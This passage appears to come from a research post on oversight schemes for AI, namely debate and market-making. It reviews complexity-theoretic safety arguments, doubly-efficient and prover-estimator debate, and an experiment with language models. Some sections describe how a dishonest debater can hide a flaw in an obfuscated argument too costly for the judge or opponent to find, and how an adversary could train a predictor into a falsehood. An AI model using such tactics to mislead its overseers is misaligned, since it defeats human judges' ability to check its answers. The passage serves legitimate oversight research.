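3. So we can't build machines that behave as these schemes' equilibria require.
4. The existing arguments for the schemes' safety are about those equilibria.
5. So the existing arguments don't show that the machines we would actually get are safe.

The commenter noted that step 2 assumes PSPACE is larger than P. The argument needs no such assumption for market-making, because EXP is larger than P by the time hierarchy theorem. An optimal predictor for one of the hardest problems in EXP can't run in polynomial time, since that would put the problem in P. Every polynomial-time predictor is therefore wrong about some questions, and by Hubinger's induction, an adversary could move its forecast on at least one question.

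Someone objected to step 1 that an ordinary computer can run an exponential-time program, and will finish if the question is short. The commenter's step 1 was about what machines can do in practice as questions get longer. Another reader doubted that the classes correspond to anything about real AI systems. This reader imagined that people have no good method for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, and an AI system invents a fast one. The problem was already in P, but nobody had written the program. If most useful AI work is like this, ranking schemes by how far they reach beyond P measures the wrong thing.

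### The classes as an analogy

One reply was that P only stands in for what the human judge can do. On that reading, step 1 becomes the claim that we can't build a machine that solves problems the judge can't, which is much less plausible. The commenter who made the argument had read Hubinger's post literally, since the post doesn't call its results analogies. But the literal reading has an odd consequence, because if people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it, no machine can ever solve a problem that people can't.

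Hubinger said he had made the assumptions the proofs needed. He thought it reasonable to treat the proofs as something like analogies that indicate how powerful each scheme is in theory. In the opinion he drafted for his newsletter, Shah agreed that the theorems don't apply directly to real models and people. He still found them worthwhile, and compared them to a proof that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. He has much more faith in an algorithm that began with such a proof, even if people later changed it for practical use.

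That comparison works best for a scheme in which a model slightly short of the optimum gives only slightly worse answers. Market-making's long chains of quotations don't have this property, because a tiny error rate per link can make the final answer useless. Hubinger accepted that arguments about the equilibrium don't necessarily apply to real models. He didn't think this necessarily counted against a scheme, since it only means that someone must find guarantees that hold away from the equilibrium.

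If the proofs are analogies, it matters how closely the strategy in a proof resembles what the models will do in use. This partly supports the complaint that Hubinger's proofs, unlike those for debate, simulate Turing machines. The most realistic strategy for market-making is the one for sums, where an answer depends on the predictor's answers about the parts, as a company's accounts depend on those of its departments. But adding up a list is in P, and the strategy that reaches EXP looks much less like anything a person would do with evidence.

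### Giving the honest debater a limit

Debate has the same difficulty, but researchers have made more theoretical progress on it there. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that an honest debater can win with limited computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

They treat human judgement as a black box that answers short yes-or-no questions. Suppose a written procedure, which may call for human judgement at some steps, would answer the question correctly in T steps. The simplest debate goes as follows:

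1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Where it calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would answer.
2. Bob points to a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, putting at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. If the procedure has a million steps, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so the honest debater does about 20 times the work of following the procedure, apart from a constant factor. A person answers one question instead of up to a million.

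This version uses cross-examination and lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript. Without these two features, Alice and Bob can repeatedly halve the computation, as in the PSPACE proof. The honest debater's limit stays the same, but the judge's time grows with the memory the procedure uses.

People answer questions of judgement differently, so a second version uses probabilities. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the procedure excludes studies with clear flaws. Alice gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would call one study flawed. If Bob challenges this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

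Small errors in these probabilities could add up over many steps, so the theorem also requires that when the probabilities of the human answers change by some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with K² and stays constant only if K does. Even with K = 1, the numbers in the written protocol mean that settling one challenged step takes about 20 million human judgements, so nobody could run the protocol as written. A computer-checked version of the proof uses somewhat different numbers, and the theorem is about how the number of judgements grows rather than how large it is.

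Both versions need a procedure whose steps people could judge, and debaters who predict those judgements accurately. The guaranteed reach is therefore smaller than PSPACE. It covers questions that people could settle by checking a polynomial-length transcript, and questions where Alice must first propose a solution that people could check this way. The limit on Alice's work doesn't include the time she spends finding the solution, though.

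Hubinger ranks schemes only by how far beyond P they take the judge. The 2023 theorems also cover improvements inside P, where a scheme can reduce the number of human judgements needed from a million to one. The wind turbine example would count as such an improvement, provided people could judge each step of the new method.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which showed that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, also shows that such a debate can settle exactly the problems in the class PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

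To keep the judge's reading this short, Alice writes out the judge's computation as a circuit of logic gates, giving the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, output and two inputs, which takes log₂ m + 3 bits for a circuit of m gates.

For a question of a million bits, the paper puts the number of bits the judge must read at only around 20. This is log₂ n, where n is the length of the question in bits, and it is roughly the minimum for any debate if the answer depends on every bit of the question. The judge's computation may need more gates than the question has bits, but even with n³ gates the formula gives only about 63.

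However, these debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. The only easy case is a problem that a small circuit can solve, because Alice and Bob then only need to run the circuit. For harder problems, giving the judge less to read doesn't reduce the honest debater's work.

### Flaws that are too costly to find

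The 2023 theorems don't help if the version of an argument that people can judge is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, explains how this could happen. Computer scientists commonly assume that a Turing machine can run any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. If so, everything an AI system computes also has a version in steps that people can judge. But if that version takes the cube of the system's number of steps, a computation of 10,000 steps becomes one of a trillion.

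The debaters could try to write out only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. She writes the short version, Bob picks a step, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. This works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong.

The standard counterexample uses a number of, say, 600 digits, the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows this, but neither he nor Alice can tell which one it is, so he doesn't know which to challenge. An argument with a flaw hidden in this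 way is called an obfuscated argument.

The post considers letting Bob test Alice with a problem whose answer he already knows. He chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors, so he can catch her if she bluffs. One reader pointed out that she could answer "I don't know", and the reply was that nobody yet knew how to formalise when that should count against her. Bob also can't always set such a test, because for some problems based on cryptographic functions it is hard to construct even one example with a known solution.

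Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried another approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice can then claim that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a 0.999 probability of being true. The probabilities he gives to each claim being false then add up to 1, which fits his knowledge that exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is, so she can't expect to win by disputing any of his probabilities. Bob no longer has to find the flaw to show that her argument fails.

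*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarizes the guarantee as saying that honest debaters with about as much computing power as their opponents can win, assuming stability. Stability means that the conclusion doesn't depend too sensitively on the probabilities of the smaller claims. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps that must all hold. If Bob gives each one a probability of 0.999 and treats them as independent, the conclusion gets only 0.37, although he is off by just 0.001 on each step. The protocol may be unable to confirm such an argument. Even without stability, an honest estimator can defeat any incorrect argument, so the drawback is that some true conclusions go unproved.

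### What a theorem for market-making would have to show

Prover-estimator debate looks a little like market-making, since one model assigns probabilities and the other tries to show that they should change. Nobody appears to have proved a comparable theorem for market-making. Such a theorem would have to describe a class of questions that a predictor with limited computing power can answer correctly. It would also have to show that a similarly limited adversary can expose any predictor that answers them wrongly, and that training corrects it with a reasonable number of human judgements.

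For a computation of T steps, where T is small enough to run, much of this looks achievable. The predictor can run the computation and read off any entry in the table of states and symbols. The adversary can run it too, and use Hubinger's induction as a search:

1. Start with a question that the predictor answers wrongly.
2. Ask the predictor the few questions that the judge's permitted argument would quote.
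3. If all the replies are right, stop, because the argument will move the forecast on this question.
4. If a reply is wrong, go to that question, which is about an earlier step, and repeat.

The judge can check the entries at step 0 directly, so the search ends after at most about T moves, where T is the number of steps in the computation. A computation of 1,000 steps could have a single bad entry among about a million, and the search would find it in at most about a thousand moves. Sampling training questions at random would usually take far longer.

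The adversary in Hubinger's procedure doesn't choose the training questions, but it would need to. Letting it do so would extend his suggestion of sometimes training on the quoted questions. A theorem would also have to show that correcting entries one at a time eventually makes the predictor right about all of them, without old mistakes returning.

The search also requires an adversary that has the right answers, and in the factoring example neither model has them. Suppose each question is whether the 600-digit number has a factor in a given range. The judge checks single numbers by division. For a longer range, the judge accepts the answer implied by the predictor's answers for the two halves. The predictor can search ranges of up to a million numbers and answers "no" for anything longer.

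There are about 10²⁹⁴ ranges of a million numbers below the square root, and exactly one contains a factor. The only "no" answer the adversary can correct is the one for the range that combines that million with the million next to it, and neither model can find that range. But both models can work out that the answer for the full range is "yes", because a fast test shows that the number isn't prime. If the predictor forecasts "yes", the adversary can show the judge the predictor's "no" answers for the two halves and convince the judge of "no". Training would then teach the predictor to answer "no" for the full range, even though both models can work out that this is false.

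Probabilities might help here, as they do in prover-estimator debate. The predictor could give each half a probability of 0.5, and the judge could add them to get the correct total of 1. Turning this into a theorem would require finding market-making's equivalent of the stability condition.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh come closest to a theorem that includes costs, but they put prices on messages, not on computation. Their framework requires the best message given what the model itself knows, which would suit limited models, but it also assumes that agents are ideal reasoners. An ideal reasoner who knows a 600-digit number also knows its factors, since they follow from the number by logic alone. The framework therefore can't represent a flaw that would take too much computation to find.

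### An experiment with language models

No theorem covers limited models, so experiments are the only evidence about how they behave under the scheme. In the fullest experiment, which Gho and colleagues published in November 2025, copies of one model played both the predictor and the adversary. The predictor gave a claim and its reasoning with each forecast. The adversary replied with a single sentence and was prompted not to make up information.

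The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The table shows how much accuracy changed on average between the first judgement and the last, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | Everyday ethical dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
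| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | General knowledge and inference | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | Basic moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | Fairness and impartiality | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(The paper prints −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but that average leaves out GPT-4.1 nano, which gained 2.5 points.)

Gains varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three Llama models gained about 1 on average. Qwen3 8B gained between 11 and 18 points on every benchmark, while the smallest Qwen3 model hardly changed. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because very small ones can't make good use of the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. The largest Qwen3 model is an exception on Scruples, where it gained 13 points.

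It is hard to tell from the first and last judgements how much of the gain came from the market. By its last judgement, a model could have written ten judgements and read nine arguments, so it had used much more computing power than for its first. Some of the improvement might have come simply from asking the model to think again. Gho and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have gained more because its training emphasised step-by-step reasoning. A control with the same number of attempts but no adversary would have helped to separate the effect of the market from the effect of repeated attempts.

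The experiment isn't evidence for or against the complexity claims. It involved no training, no human judge and no quotation, so it left out the step that lets market-making go beyond what the judge can check. The predictor gave its own view instead of forecasting someone else's. The questions also had a fixed, modest difficulty, whereas complexity classes concern how the resources needed to answer a question grow with its size.

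The only other test I would count is Holmes's notebook, a course project from June 2024. Holmes showed that open-weight language models could play both parts, but didn't try to measure whether the scheme works.

A more relevant experiment could use Shah's lists of numbers. Researchers would train a predictor on lists of different lengths, let the adversary quote the predictor's answers for the two halves of a list, and have the judge check a single addition each time. They could then measure the predictor's accuracy on lists longer than any in training, and compare it with the accuracy of a predictor that had the same training but an adversary that couldn't quote.
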